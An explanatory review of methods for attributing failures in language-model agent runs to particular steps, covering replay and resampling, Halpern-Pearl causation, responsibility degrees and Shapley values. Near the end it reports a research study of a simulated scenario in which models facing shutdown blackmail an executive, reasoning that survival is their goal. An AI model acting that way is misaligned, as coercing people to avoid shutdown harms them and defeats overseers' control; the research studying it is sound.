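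Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, uses Shah's operations on a chain in which such slips happen. Each of the four steps produces a 0 or a 1. The first and third have no influence on anything. The second is a retrieval, which returns 0 or 1 with equal probability. The fourth is a tool call that copies the retrieved value with probability 0.9 and reverses it otherwise. The outcome is the average of the two steps that matter:

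$$y = \tfrac{1}{2}\,a_{\text{retrieval}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,a_{\text{tool}}$$

In the run to be explained, both values are 1, so the outcome is 1. Mahale resamples each step and measures three effects, which differ in what happens afterwards:

- **Marginal total effect:** later steps decide again, with new random draws. This is the quantity in Shah's estimator.
- **Total effect with the same draws:** later steps can respond to the change, but they use the random draws of the original run.
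- **Direct effect:** later actions stay exactly as they were.

Writing $u$ for the random draws after step $k$ and $a_{>k}$ for the later actions, with a star for their values in the original run, we get

$$\text{TE}_{\text{marg}}(k) = \mathbb{E}_{a'_k,\,u}\left[Y(a'_k, u)\right] - y$$

$$\text{TE}_{\text{same}}(k) = \mathbb{E}_{a'_k}\left[Y(a'_k, u^*)\right] - y$$

$$\text{DE}(k) = \mathbb{E}_{a'_k}\left[Y(a'_k, a^*_{>k})\right] - y$$

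The values for this run are:

| Step | Marginal total effect | Total effect, same draws | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, idle | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| 3, idle | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 4, tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

The first column has the same ties as the corridor, and Mahale proves that they occur in every run of this chain. Reusing the random draws breaks the ties. If the first step changes but the retrieval uses its old draw, the retrieval returns 1 again and the outcome stays at 1.

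Comparing the retrieval's two remaining numbers separates its direct effect on the outcome from its effect through the tool call. With the same draws, a new retrieved value of 0 makes the tool call produce 0 as well, so the outcome falls to 0 half the time and the average effect is −0.50. If the tool call stays at 1 whatever the retrieval returns, only the retrieval's own half of the outcome can change, and the average effect is −0.25. The other −0.25 is the effect through the tool call.

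The fraction of a retrieval's effect that was indirect can't be read as a share of the total when the direct and indirect effects have opposite signs. For example, a retrieved document might support approving a loan while also making a later check more likely to raise a flag. In Mahale's numerical example, the direct effect is −0.10 and the indirect effect is +0.40, so the total is +0.30 and the indirect share is 133%. Mahale had planned to rank steps by this share before noticing the problem, and now leaves it undefined in such cases.

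### An exact zero and a disagreement

An idle step always has a total effect of zero when the draws stay the same, but a step with zero total effect isn't always idle. In one run out of ten, the tool call reverses the retrieved value. With the same draw, it also reverses any new value, so when one half of the outcome rises, the other half falls by the same amount. The outcome is 0.5 whatever the retrieval returns, and the retrieval's total effect is exactly zero. More replays wouldn't change this, because there is no sampling error to remove. The retrieval still has a direct effect on the outcome, of size 0.25.

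The cancellation is exact only because the two halves have equal weight. Mahale tried five other weightings and found no exact zeros. Still, anyone who sees a zero for a single run can't tell whether the step had no effect or had effects that cancelled out. The marginal effect is zero in these runs as well. By our calculation, comparing continuations that keep the retrieval with continuations that resample it would still show a difference of 0.45, because the tool call usually copies the value when it is resampled. That comparison describes the retrieval's usual effect on the outcome, though, and in this run the tool call undid that effect.

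Resampling also gives an influence estimate of zero for a fixed habit, such as always picking up the key, because the agent repeats it in every replay. Mahale therefore recommends reporting how often resampling produced a different action. If the action never changed, the replays did not measure the step's influence.

Mahale also compared the step with the largest same-draws effect to Shah's point of commitment in 60 runs of the chain. The point of commitment was the tool call in every run. The step with the largest same-draws effect was the retrieval in 52 runs and the tool call in the other eight, where the tool call had reversed the retrieved value.

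Both answers are correct. The tool call was the last step where the outcome could still change, and the value returned by the retrieval made most of the difference. But which step comes last depends on a small detail, whether the tool call always copies the retrieved value. If it did, resampling it would have no effect, and the point of commitment would move back to the retrieval. Similarly, in the refund run, the rule identifies the decision instead of the payment only if the agent reliably pays once it has decided to.

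### Holding later steps still in a real agent

The same-draws and direct effects are easy to compute in a simulated chain. They are harder to compute for a language-model agent, because changing a step soon leads to a different conversation, which the old random draws and actions may no longer fit.

A language model picks each token by drawing a random number and finding which token's interval it falls in. Reusing the number in a changed context doesn't guarantee the same token, because a change in one token's probability shifts the intervals of all the tokens after it. For two sets of token probabilities $p$ and $q$, the best possible method of matching draws makes the two branches agree with probability

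$$\sum_i \min(p_i, q_i)$$

Mahale compared the two approaches on artificial probabilities for which this sum is 0.82. With 32 possible tokens, reusing the number made the branches agree up to 63% of the time. With 100,000 tokens, which is closer to a real model's vocabulary, agreement fell as low as 0.4%. The better method still reached 82%, but it needs the full probabilities from both branches at every draw. Nobody has yet shown how well it works on a language model.

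Another problem with the direct effect is that the recorded actions may make no sense after the change. For example, if the agent leaves the key behind, it can't turn the key at step 9. In Mahale's chain, the fixed tool call is still possible after the retrieval changes, but the agent would choose it only one time in ten. Mahale recommends reporting this probability next to every direct effect.

*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) shows how fast real runs diverge. Its researchers removed the action a web agent chose at the first step, then let the agent continue. At the next step, the original and altered runs chose the same action in only 28% of cases, and the pages they reached shared about half their words. Replaying the old clicks on the new pages would mostly be meaningless, so researchers can usually measure only a total effect for agents like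 this one.

### Was it the correction or the second chance?

Researchers who re-run real agents usually force a correction instead of resampling, because they want to repair the failure. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest version. For each step of a failed run, a language model proposes three small corrections, and the step counts as causally responsible if at least one of them leads to success.

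By this measure, CausalFlow repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 42.7%. The rate ranged from 21.9% on hard web-search questions to 52.4% on school mathematics. The researchers executed the corrected runs only for the programming tasks, which supplied 201 of the repairs. For the other 354, a language model predicted whether the corrected run would have succeeded. The researchers checked samples of these predictions by hand on the two web-browsing benchmarks and found that 91% and 86% of those they could judge were correct.

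The model proposing corrections also saw the right answer, but was told not to use it directly. Without the answer, the share of successful proposals fell from 63% to 41% on the web-search questions and rose slightly, from 54% to 61%, on the programming tasks. The answer therefore seems to matter most where no program can check the result.

Like AgenTracer's automatic labels, the scoring rule can count a luckier second attempt as a correction that helped, and allowing three tries makes this more likely. Suppose the agent in the corridor turned the key the wrong way. After a harmless change at step 5, at least one of the three new attempts would succeed with probability $1 - 0.1^3 = 0.999$, so every wandering step would almost certainly count as responsible. CausalFlow does not compare these results with replays that leave the step unchanged.

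In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) treat each diagnosis as a hypothesis to test. A failed run often contains several attempts, each starting with a new plan, so they split the run where each plan begins. For each attempt, a language model suggests which step went wrong and rewrites the plan or the instruction there. The system then resumes from a saved checkpoint, three times per edit. On the tasks behind the hand-crafted half of Who&When, 17.6% of these continuations succeeded. The rate was 27.5% on easier questions of the same kind and 49.0% on mathematics problems with a different agent system.

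DoVer calls a diagnosis validated if at least two of the three continuations succeed. It counts a diagnosis as refuted if the agents mostly carried out the edit but made little progress. For the harder web tasks, the results were:

| Source of the tasks | Edits tested | Validated | Partly validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 72 | 15% | 4% | 14% | 67% |
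| GAIA | 99 | 16% | 5% | 21% | 58% |

In one refuted case, the diagnosis was that the web-browsing agent had failed to find a file. The edit told the agent to open the file, but it had already done so, and the run failed again. In an inconclusive case, the edit told the agent to jump to the bottom of a page, but it had no tool for doing so. After the researchers gave the agent that tool and improved its handling of PDFs, DoVer solved three previously inconclusive cases. A failed repair can therefore mean that the agent couldn't carry out the correction, even if the diagnosis was right.

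A successful repair is also ambiguous, because the agent might have succeeded without the edit. If an agent would succeed from the restored point 30% of the time anyway, an edit that did nothing would still pass DoVer's test, which requires success in at least two of three runs, 22% of the time. Ma and colleagues compared their edits with two methods that give the agents feedback at the end of the run, and neither method rescued any of 26 failures. They did not compare their edits with restarting from the same points without an edit.

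Canale and Soulis include that missing comparison. They replace action $a_t$ with a correction $a'$, run five continuations, and subtract the success rate of five continuations in which the agent repeats its original action:

$$\hat{\rho}(t,a') = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(t,a') - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(t,a_t)$$

On average, the result is $Q^\pi(s_t,a') - Q^\pi(s_t,a_t)$, which measures how much better the correction is than what the agent did. The second term works like a placebo. One test used 13 models as diagnosers on 62 failed runs of office tasks, with an average of 66 steps per run.

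Restarting at a random step with the agent's own action led to success 27.7% of the time, even though the researchers had selected failures that looked stable. Subtracting the matching placebo left a difference of −0.6 points. When they restarted the same runs at the first irreversible action, only 3.5% succeeded on average. How often an agent recovers by itself thus depends on where it restarts, so the placebo has to start from the same step as the correction.

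After this subtraction, the best diagnoser, Grok 4.7, still raised the success rate by 51.3 points. None of the differences between the 13 models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In one run, nine models each corrected an email at step 43, and success rose from one in five to at least four in five. Another model changed a refund amount at step 42, and success fell from three in five to none.

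Following the last-step rule also lowers scores under replay, although the rule beat the judges on the runs that Naagarajan and Streif examined. When Canale and Soulis forced GPT-6.1 Sol to make its correction at the last step, its score fell from 45.2 to 28.1 points.

A step where a correction works may not be the step where the failure began. Suppose an agent skips a policy document at step 5 and pays the wrong refund at step 40. Making it read the document or pay the right amount could make the run succeed, and Canale and Soulis count both corrections as correct. When they instead scored each model by how often it chose the step that most other models chose, GPT-6 Astra ranked first, although it had ranked eighth in actual repairs.

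### What deleting a document reveals

In *Bridge Evidence*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) change what the agent observes. Their agent answers questions by searching Wikipedia up to four times. For each document the agent reads, they delete that document from the search results and re-run the search from that point. They score each deletion by its combined effect on the final answer, the quality of the next search and the number of turns.

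One question was about the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. An early document gave the governor's name, Linda Lingle, but not her party. A reader who had only that document couldn't answer the question, but the agent used the name in its next search and found the party. Without the document, it never learned whose party to look up.

Across 23,322 deletions from runs on 1,000 questions, the effect of deleting a document had almost no correlation (−0.026) with how much that document alone helped a reader. About 35.7% of the documents helped the agent by the combined score without helping the reader. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues point out that this figure adds little to the near-zero correlation. Only 3.3% of documents helped the reader at all, so the figure would be 35.6% even if the two measures were unrelated.

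The median effect of deleting a document was zero on all three measures. The average effects were also small, with deletion improving the final answer very slightly. The researchers compared each altered run with the single original run, so any chance difference between the two counts as an effect of the document. They set the model to always choose its most probable token, which reduces such differences but doesn't eliminate them. Even without randomness, deleting an irrelevant document alters the text the model reads and might change a close decision. Deleting irrelevant documents as a control would show how often that happens.

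### What a replay costs and what it needs

Testing every step takes a lot of computation. A 60-step run needs 12,000 continuations if each step is kept in 100 and resampled in another 100. Since the average continuation covers about half the run, this is as much work as 6,000 complete runs. DoVer avoids most of this work by testing only the steps that a judge suspects, but it can't find a cause that the judge overlooked. CausalFlow tests each step with three corrections, and its main experiments cost about $85 in model calls, or roughly 15 cents per repair. Three tries are enough to find many repairs, but too few to estimate a probability.

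A model running on a provider's servers may give different answers to the same prompt even when a user turns random sampling off. Mahale cites an experiment in which Thinking Machines Lab sent a model the same prompt 1,000 times with sampling off and got 80 different answers, all identical for the first 102 tokens. The answers varied because the server grouped requests differently as its load changed. The variation disappeared when the company used software designed to give the same result for any grouping.

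Luan and colleagues measured the consequences for whole agent systems. With random sampling off, re-running a failed task reproduced the failure 68% of the time from the start and 81% of the time when they supplied the recorded beginning. They also compared ways of repairing 536 failures. The best method that restarted the whole task fixed 6.9% of them in up to three attempts, while a single correction at a suspicious step fixed 20.2%. Shah reports how often a replayed agent chooses the recorded action, and recommends local models with a fixed random seed for exact repetition. Mahale adds that a difference smaller than the variation between unchanged replays should not count as an effect.

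Tools that act on the outside world limit replay more severely. Re-running the refund agent 100 times with real tools could pay the customer 100 times. Shah uses imitation tools, and Canale and Soulis use a simulated office that they can reset. Mahale proposes labeling each tool in advance by whether its actions are harmless to repeat or reversible. A replay system should block dangerous tools and record each run it blocks, because leaving those runs out changes what the average measures.

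Ordinary transcripts are usually not enough to re-run an agent from a chosen step. Ma and colleagues couldn't restart the published Who&When runs from their message logs, so they ran the tasks again and saved the full state at every step. Adding checkpoints to the two agent systems took considerable engineering. Recording can also change how an agent performs. When Bonagiri and colleagues required their mathematics agent to write its work as labelled steps, its accuracy fell from 88% to 75%, and their repairs only brought it back to 88%.

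Mahale lists twelve requirements for records that would let someone attribute an outcome later. The records should include the order of the steps, their full inputs and outputs, and the outside data that each tool read. To make the run repeatable, they should also include the exact model and software versions and the source of each random draw. Storing the random source adds almost no overhead if designers plan for it, but nobody can reconstruct it afterwards. Storing the model's probabilities for every token adds the most overhead. Mahale also wants a fixed rule to decide the outcome, because a judge's inconsistency would otherwise be hard to separate from the effect of the step. No company has yet tried to meet all of the requirements.

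European law doesn't currently require such records. Under the EU's AI Act, people affected by certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems have had a right to an explanation since August 2, 2026. Mahale doesn't read this as a right to know which step was responsible. The Act's logging duties for these systems don't start until December 2, 2027, and the Act sets no minimum log content for most of the systems. Providers will have to keep a system's technical description for ten years but its logs for only six months.

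## How is credit shared when several steps matter together?

Changing one step at a time gives misleading answers when the outcome depends on a combination of steps. Suppose the corridor has two keys, one at step 2 and one at step 5, and either one opens the door. The agent takes each key with probability 0.5, whether or not it already has one, and always turns the key the right way.

In one run, the agent leaves both keys behind and fails. Taking either key would have prevented the failure, so each mistake was necessary for it. If each necessary step counts as 1, the blame for this one failure adds up to 2. In another run, the agent takes both keys and succeeds. It would still have succeeded without either one of them, so neither was necessary and the credit adds up to 0, even though the agent would have failed with no key. Philosophers call this second pattern overdetermination.

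Joint failures are likely wherever a system has safeguards. For example, when one agent invents a fact and a second agent fails to catch it, either agent could have prevented the failure.

Changes in value depend on which key comes first, even though the keys are interchangeable. In the failed run, the chance of success falls from 0.75 to 0.5 and then to 0. In the successful run, it rises to 1 at the first key, so the second gets no credit.

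### Causes that depend on a contingency

In 2001, Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of causation that handles overdetermination. Under it, a step can be a cause if the outcome would depend on that step after some change elsewhere, called a contingency. Suppose an agent picks up two keys, either of which is enough for it to succeed. Its success doesn't depend on the first key, but it would if the agent had left the second one, so the first key counts as a cause. The second key is a cause for the same reason.

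Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, compares this definition with two later versions. All three describe a situation with variables, and with equations that determine each variable from the others. In the original version, $X = x$ is a cause of an outcome $\varphi$ under three conditions:

1. $X = x$ and $\varphi$ both happened.
2. There are other variables $W$, and values $x'$ and $w'$, for which

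$$[X \leftarrow x',\ W \leftarrow w']\ \neg\varphi \qquad\text{and}\qquad [X \leftarrow x,\ W \leftarrow w']\ \varphi$$

3. $X$ contains nothing superfluous.

The arrows mean "set to", and $\neg\varphi$ means that the outcome does not happen. Under the contingency $W = w'$, the outcome must not happen when $X$ changes. It must still happen when $X$ keeps its actual value, even if any of the variables outside $W$ return to their actual values.

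Let $K_1$ be 1 if the agent takes the first key, $K_2$ be 1 if it takes the second, and $D$ be 1 if the door opens. Either key opens the door, so $D = K_1 \lor K_2$. To test the first key, suppose that $K_2 = 0$. Then $K_1 = 0$ gives $D = 0$ and $K_1 = 1$ gives $D = 1$, so the first key is a cause. In the failed run, changing either $K_1$ or $K_2$ to 1 opens the door without any contingency, so each mistake is a cause under all three versions.

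A definition that allows hypothetical changes to the situation can count odd things as causes. In one of Halpern's examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a cup of coffee that nobody has poisoned. The original definition counts the antidote as a cause of the drinker's survival, because survival would depend on it if the coffee were poisoned. Halpern's 2015 version only allows variables to be held at their actual values when testing for a cause, so the antidote is no longer a cause by itself.

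Under the 2015 version, picking up the first key isn't a cause by itself either, because the door would still open if the agent picked up only the second. The cause is the two pick-ups together, and each is part of it. Each mistake in the failed run is still a cause by itself, so this version distinguishes the joint failure from the overdetermined success.

The answer also depends on which variables the model contains. Suppose the record shows the agent opened the door with the first key while the second stayed in its bag. We can add a variable for whether the agent used the second key, and hold it at "no". Removing the first key now leaves the door shut, so the first key is a cause by itself and the second is not. Halpern reasons the same way about two people who throw rocks at a bottle, where the first rock shatters it and the second would have done so a moment later.

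### How many changes away?

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn the original definition into a number. They count the smallest number $k$ of other variables that would have to change before the outcome depended on the step:

$$\text{degree of responsibility} = \frac{1}{k+1}$$

A step that isn't a cause has a degree of responsibility of 0. In the failed run, the outcome already depends on each mistake, so $k = 0$ and each has a degree of 1. In the successful run, one other key has to be removed before the outcome depends on a given pick-up, so $k = 1$ and each pick-up has a degree of 1/2. With ten interchangeable keys, each pick-up would have a degree of 1/10. In Chockler and Halpern's election example, if a candidate wins 6–5, each supporter has a degree of 1. If the result is 11–0, five other people would have to switch before one vote mattered, so each supporter has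 a degree of 1/6.

These degrees measure how close the outcome came to depending on one step, so they are useful for checking redundancy. If three interchangeable components each have a degree of 1/3 for a system's success, the system can survive the loss of any two. The degrees are not shares of a total. They add up to 2 for the two mistakes and about 1.8 for the eleven votes.

People seem to judge responsibility in a similar way. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of research on how people explain events, describes an experiment based on a triangle-counting game in which Chockler and Halpern's measure was better than the simple necessity test at predicting how participants assigned responsibility within a group.

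Responsibility doesn't depend on what the agent knew, so Chockler and Halpern define blame as the degree of responsibility the agent should have expected, given its beliefs before acting. In a firing squad of ten, only one rifle holds live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman who has it bears a responsibility of 1 for the death and the others bear none, but each has a blame of 1/10. Similarly, an agent that left both keys because a tool had reported that the door was open could have a responsibility of 1 and a blame close to 0.

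### Dividing the outcome into shares

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its members, does produce shares. Imagine adding the steps of a run one at a time, in some order. A step contributes the change in the outcome when it joins, and its Shapley value is the average of this contribution over all possible orders. If $N$ is the set of all $n$ steps and $v(S)$ is the outcome when only the steps in $S$ are in place, then

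$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the steps in $S$ come before step $i$. A set like $S$ is called a coalition. The values add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$. Interchangeable steps get equal values, and a step gets 0 if adding it never changes a coalition's value.

Applying the formula requires deciding what happens at the steps outside $S$. One choice is to replace each of those actions with its opposite. The failure then occurs only with both mistakes, so whichever joins $S$ second contributes 1. Each is second in half of the orders, so each gets 1/2. In the successful run, whichever key joins first contributes 1, so each key also gets 1/2. This removes both the double blame and the missing credit, but it gives the two runs identical scores.

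Shah instead lets the agent choose again at the steps outside $S$, and defines $v(S)$ as the probability of the outcome:

| Steps held as they were | Chance of failure (left both keys) | Chance of success (took both keys) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Step 2 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Step 5 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

In the failed run, each mistake contributes 0.25 if it is added first and 0.50 if it is added second, so each gets 0.375. In the successful run, each key contributes 0.25 if it is added first and 0 if it is added second, so each gets 0.125. The keys get less credit because this agent usually succeeds anyway. Adding the steps in the order they happened gives exactly the changes in value along the run. The Shapley value averages that credit with the credit from every other order.

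Shah tested the method on a simulated process that ends badly only if two steps both go wrong. The estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for those steps and about 0 for a third. They added up to 0.909, close to the exact total of 0.91. The exact total is $1 - q^2$, where $q$ is the chance that a resampled step goes wrong, so $q$ was 0.3 and each of the two steps should have received 0.455. By our calculation, resampling one step at a time would give 0.91 and 0.70, which together far exceed the total. The estimator therefore handles a joint failure well when neither step influences the other.

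### The cost of trying combinations

A 60-step run has about $10^{18}$ possible coalitions, so Shah samples random orders of the steps and pairs each order with its reverse. With only two steps, one such pair gives the exact average. For 60 steps, 100 orders with 20 continuations per coalition still require 120,000 continuations, ten times as many as the single-step comparison described earlier. Reusing results for repeated coalitions would save work, but Shah avoids it because it would make the estimates look more certain than they are.

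*SkillShapley* (2026) reuses results. It values each step of a written skill, a set of instructions that an agent follows on many tasks, by how well the agent performs on a benchmark. These values show which instructions are worth keeping, but not which action decided a particular run.

To find the source of a failure, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems*, combine Shapley values with causal discovery, which infers from statistical patterns what influences what. They calculate a Shapley value $\hat\phi_j$ for each agent, not for each step. They then multiply it by the improvement they would expect if that agent had performed normally:

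$$\text{score}_j = \hat\phi_j \times \left(Y_j^{\text{corrected}} - Y^{\text{original}}\right)$$

Once an agent has been identified, the algorithm compares features of the steps, such as complexity, timing and consistency. It tests which features are still related after accounting for others, builds a graph of likely influences, and ranks the steps by their estimated effect on the failure. On Who&When, the method found 36.2% of the decisive steps in algorithm-generated runs and 18.2% in the hand-crafted system's runs.

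Without Shapley values, accuracy on the algorithm-generated runs fell to 24.5%. But the researchers set aside only a tenth of the dataset for testing, or about 13 of these runs, so the drop amounts to one or two runs. The paper's main text also doesn't define how to score a coalition of agents, which the Shapley formula requires. And because Who&When has one label per run, it can't be used to test whether a method divides blame correctly between two mistakes.

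### When a later step no longer makes sense

The Shapley formula ignores the order of steps in a run. Suppose an agent takes the first key half the time, and takes the second key if and only if it doesn't have the first. This agent succeeds in every run. In one run, it takes the first key and walks past the second.

If we hold the second decision fixed and let the agent choose again at the first, half the time it leaves the first key and then walks past the second as well, because we have fixed that step. Its chance of success falls to 0.5, although the real agent would never skip both keys. With $v = 1$ for every other coalition, taking the first key gets $+0.25$ and walking past the second gets $-0.25$, even though neither decision changed this agent's chance of success.

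If an earlier step of a language-model agent's run is changed while a later one stays fixed, the later step might edit a file that the altered run never created. One remedy is to allow only coalitions that contain the first steps of the run with none skipped, so that no action stays fixed after an earlier one has changed. But steps can then be added only in chronological order, and the method goes back to measuring the change in value at each step.

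Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026) raise the same objection for teams of agents in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, and their method avoids re-running the agents. A language model traces each scored part of the final answer back through the transcript to the information that supports it, and notes which agent supplied each piece. If agent B finds the evidence and agent E turns it into the answer, each gets half the credit. An agent that only rewrites the evidence gets no credit if E could rely on the original.

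A test of the method used 50 medical questions and three agents that worked independently, so order could not matter and exact Shapley values were available. The method's rankings had a correlation of 0.81 with the exact ones, compared with 0.58 for removing one agent at a time. It used about 14 model calls per question instead of 96. One recurring error was missing a second route to the same result, which is the two-key case. The transcript also can't show what an agent would have done without another agent's contribution.

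### Responsibility among several agents

In a shared run, one agent often acts in response to another. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) studies agents that each see only part of the situation. In one example, an assassin poisons a glass of water, and would have poisoned it one step later if it had still been clean. Saving the victim requires preventing both attempts, so the necessity test, applied to sets of actions, counts the assassin's later decision *not* to poison the water as part of the cause of death.

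Under their definition, an action can be part of a cause only if the agent would have had the same information when choosing it in the altered run. Otherwise the action is a contingency. The assassin would have seen clean water in the altered run, so only the first decision is a cause. For the same reason, walking past the second key is not a cause of the agent's success.

In another example, a bodyguard puts an antidote in the water, and an assassin who sees this poisons the wine. The 2015 version of the Halpern-Pearl definition counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause of death because, with the poisoned wine held fixed, an antidote in the wine would have saved the victim. But the assassin would then have poisoned the water instead. Blaming the bodyguard makes little sense, so Triantafyllou and colleagues require that the cause and the contingency (what is held fixed) together contain nothing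 superfluous. Under this requirement, the bodyguard's choice is not a cause, because changing the assassin's action is enough to save the victim.

Earlier researchers calculated an agent's degree of responsibility by dividing the number of its actions in a cause by the total number of actions in the cause and its contingency. By this measure, an assassin with a back-up plan has a degree of 1/2, compared with 1 for an assassin without one. Triantafyllou and colleagues leave an agent's own contingent actions out of the total, so planning a second attempt no longer lowers the agent's responsibility.

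Their method searches every combination of up to four actions and assumes full knowledge of the agents' policies and of the chance events in the run. In one five-round card game that ended in a draw, it found 19 minimal sets of changes, each of which would have turned the draw into a win. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (2023) replaces the exhaustive search with Monte Carlo tree search, which concentrates on promising combinations. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of language-model teams, discusses this research as a theoretical basis for finding out why such teams fail.

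An action can also affect the outcome by changing what other agents do. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2023), in *Agent-Specific Effects*, simulate an AI that recommends treatments for sepsis and a clinician who can override it. A different recommendation might save the patient because the treatment is better, or because it prompts the clinician to step in. To isolate the effect through the clinician, they keep the AI's actions as they were and have the clinician act as if the AI had made the other recommendation. For a group of agents $N$, the effect is

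$$\text{ASE}^N = \mathbb{E}\left[Y \mid N \text{ responds to the change, other actions stay as they were}\right] - y$$

where $y$ is the actual outcome. They looked at alternative AI actions that would have raised the chance of success by at least 0.8. Even when the clinician mostly trusted the AI, the effect through the clinician alone exceeded 0.75 for close to 40% of these actions. Records of past runs can't determine such effects without an assumption about how the same chance events would have affected a different action. In a test where the researchers knew the true effects, a wrong assumption could cause large errors.

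The effects through separate agents don't necessarily add up to their joint effect either. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, found that the effects through the AI and the clinician could differ from their joint effect by up to 95%, so they divide the joint effect with Shapley values. In one failed treatment, they estimate that overriding the AI at step 10 would have given an 82% chance of success. About 54% of the override's effect came through the patient's condition and 46% through what the AI and the clinician would have done next. They suggest that a clinician who couldn't have predicted the AI's responses should bear 73.5% of the blame, which excludes the AI's share.

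These shares can leave out an agent that gives instructions. In another experiment, the researchers made one of two agents in a grid world pick up a different object, and a language-model planner responded by sending that agent to a different destination. The agent that carried the object got all the credit that passed through agents, and the planner got none because it could not move anything itself.

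### Choosing a measure

The measures give these scores to the two keys in the original example, where the agent decides about each key independently:

| Measure | Left both keys, failed | Took both keys, succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 and 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Shapley value, opposite actions | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Shapley value, resampled actions | 0.375 and 0.375 | 0.125 and 0.125 |
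| Change in value | 0.25 and 0.50 | 0.25 and 0 |

The necessity test is enough for an engineer who wants to repair a failure. Both mistakes score 1 because fixing either one works, so the engineer can choose the easier repair. But necessity is the wrong test for deciding which steps of a successful run to delete, because it would allow someone to remove both keys. The degree of responsibility works better there, since a score of 1/2 shows that only one back-up remains.

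An investigator who wants to know whether a step contributed at all needs the Halpern-Pearl definition, or the version by Triantafyllou and colleagues if later actions responded to earlier ones. Agent-specific effects are appropriate when the dispute is about how much of the harm came through someone else's reaction.

Shapley values work well for dividing a fixed total, such as a reward shared among agents, provided that each contribution still makes sense when the others change. Most steps in a language-model agent's run don't meet that condition. Crediting each step with the change in value it produces avoids considering combinations of steps that could not occur, but it can give all the credit to the first of two interchangeable steps.

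## Do the reasons an agent writes down cause what it does?

Most language-model agents write a chain of thought, also called a reasoning trace, before they act. It often includes a reason for the next action. Suppose the agent in the corridor writes "The door will be locked, so I need this key" and then picks up the key. A reader will naturally assume that the sentence caused the action, because it comes first and explains it.

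But the same model produced both the sentence and the action after reading the same situation. It might have picked up the key just as often without writing anything about the door. Researchers can test this much as they test actions, by removing the sentence and letting the model continue.

### Which sentences change the answer?

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, ran this test on every sentence of a set of reasoning traces. For a sentence $S_i$, they compare 100 continuations that keep it with 100 that start just before it, where the model writes a new sentence $T_i$. The new sentence often means the same as the old one, which reveals little about whether the old one mattered. They therefore count only the replacements that differ in meaning, written $T_i \not\approx S_i$, which they identify with a separate model that scores how similar two sentences are. If $A$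 is the final answer when the sentence stays and $A'$ the answer when the model replaces it, the counterfactual importance of the sentence is

$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\text{KL}}\left[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\right]$$

The KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

$$D_{\text{KL}}[p \,\|\, q] = \sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

The divergence is zero if the probabilities are identical, and it is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. If a model succeeds 50% of the time with a sentence and 90% without it, the divergence is 0.37 nats. If the figures are 50% and 53%, it is 0.002 nats. The divergence shows how much a sentence changes the outcome, but not whether it makes success more or less likely.

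Bogdan and colleagues used R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small reasoning model, on ten mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They took one correct and one incorrect trace for each problem, and the traces averaged 144 sentences. Sentences that set out a plan, express doubt or go back on an earlier step had the most influence on the answer, while recalled facts and calculations had less. A second model, based on Llama, showed the same pattern.

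In one problem, the model has to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first calculates 20, using four bits for each of the five digits, but the correct answer is 19 because the first digit needs only three. The model's chance of reaching the right answer falls over several sentences, then rises sharply at the thirteenth, which proposes converting the number to decimal instead. An older test interrupts the model at a sentence and forces it to answer at once. The thirteenth sentence seems unimportant on that test because it contains no part of the answer. Across all the traces, the older test ranks calculations highest.

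The two rankings differ because resampling credits the plan instead of a calculation that the model always carries out once it has chosen that plan, even though the answer depends on the calculation. An agent gets no advantage for a key it always picks up for the same reason. The estimates are also unreliable when few of the replacement sentences differ in meaning from the original, which is more common for calculations than for plans.

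### A stated wish to survive

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) applied resampling to an adapted version of a simulated blackmail scenario in which a language model called Alex handles a company's email. Alex learns that Kyle, an executive, will erase it at five o'clock and is having an affair. Some models threaten to expose the affair unless Kyle cancels the shutdown, and their reasoning includes sentences such as "My primary goal is survival."

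The researchers collected 20 runs that ended in blackmail from each of four models, including DeepSeek-R1, and generated 100 continuations for every sentence. A language model sorted the sentences by function, such as self-preservation, identifying leverage or planning. It also sorted the responses into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

Deleting a sentence once may not remove the idea. Suppose the corridor agent writes "I'll take the key" and then succeeds 90% of the time. If researchers delete the sentence, the agent soon has the same idea again in 80% of the continuations and leaves the key behind in the rest. Its success rate falls only to 72%, even though it would never succeed without the idea.

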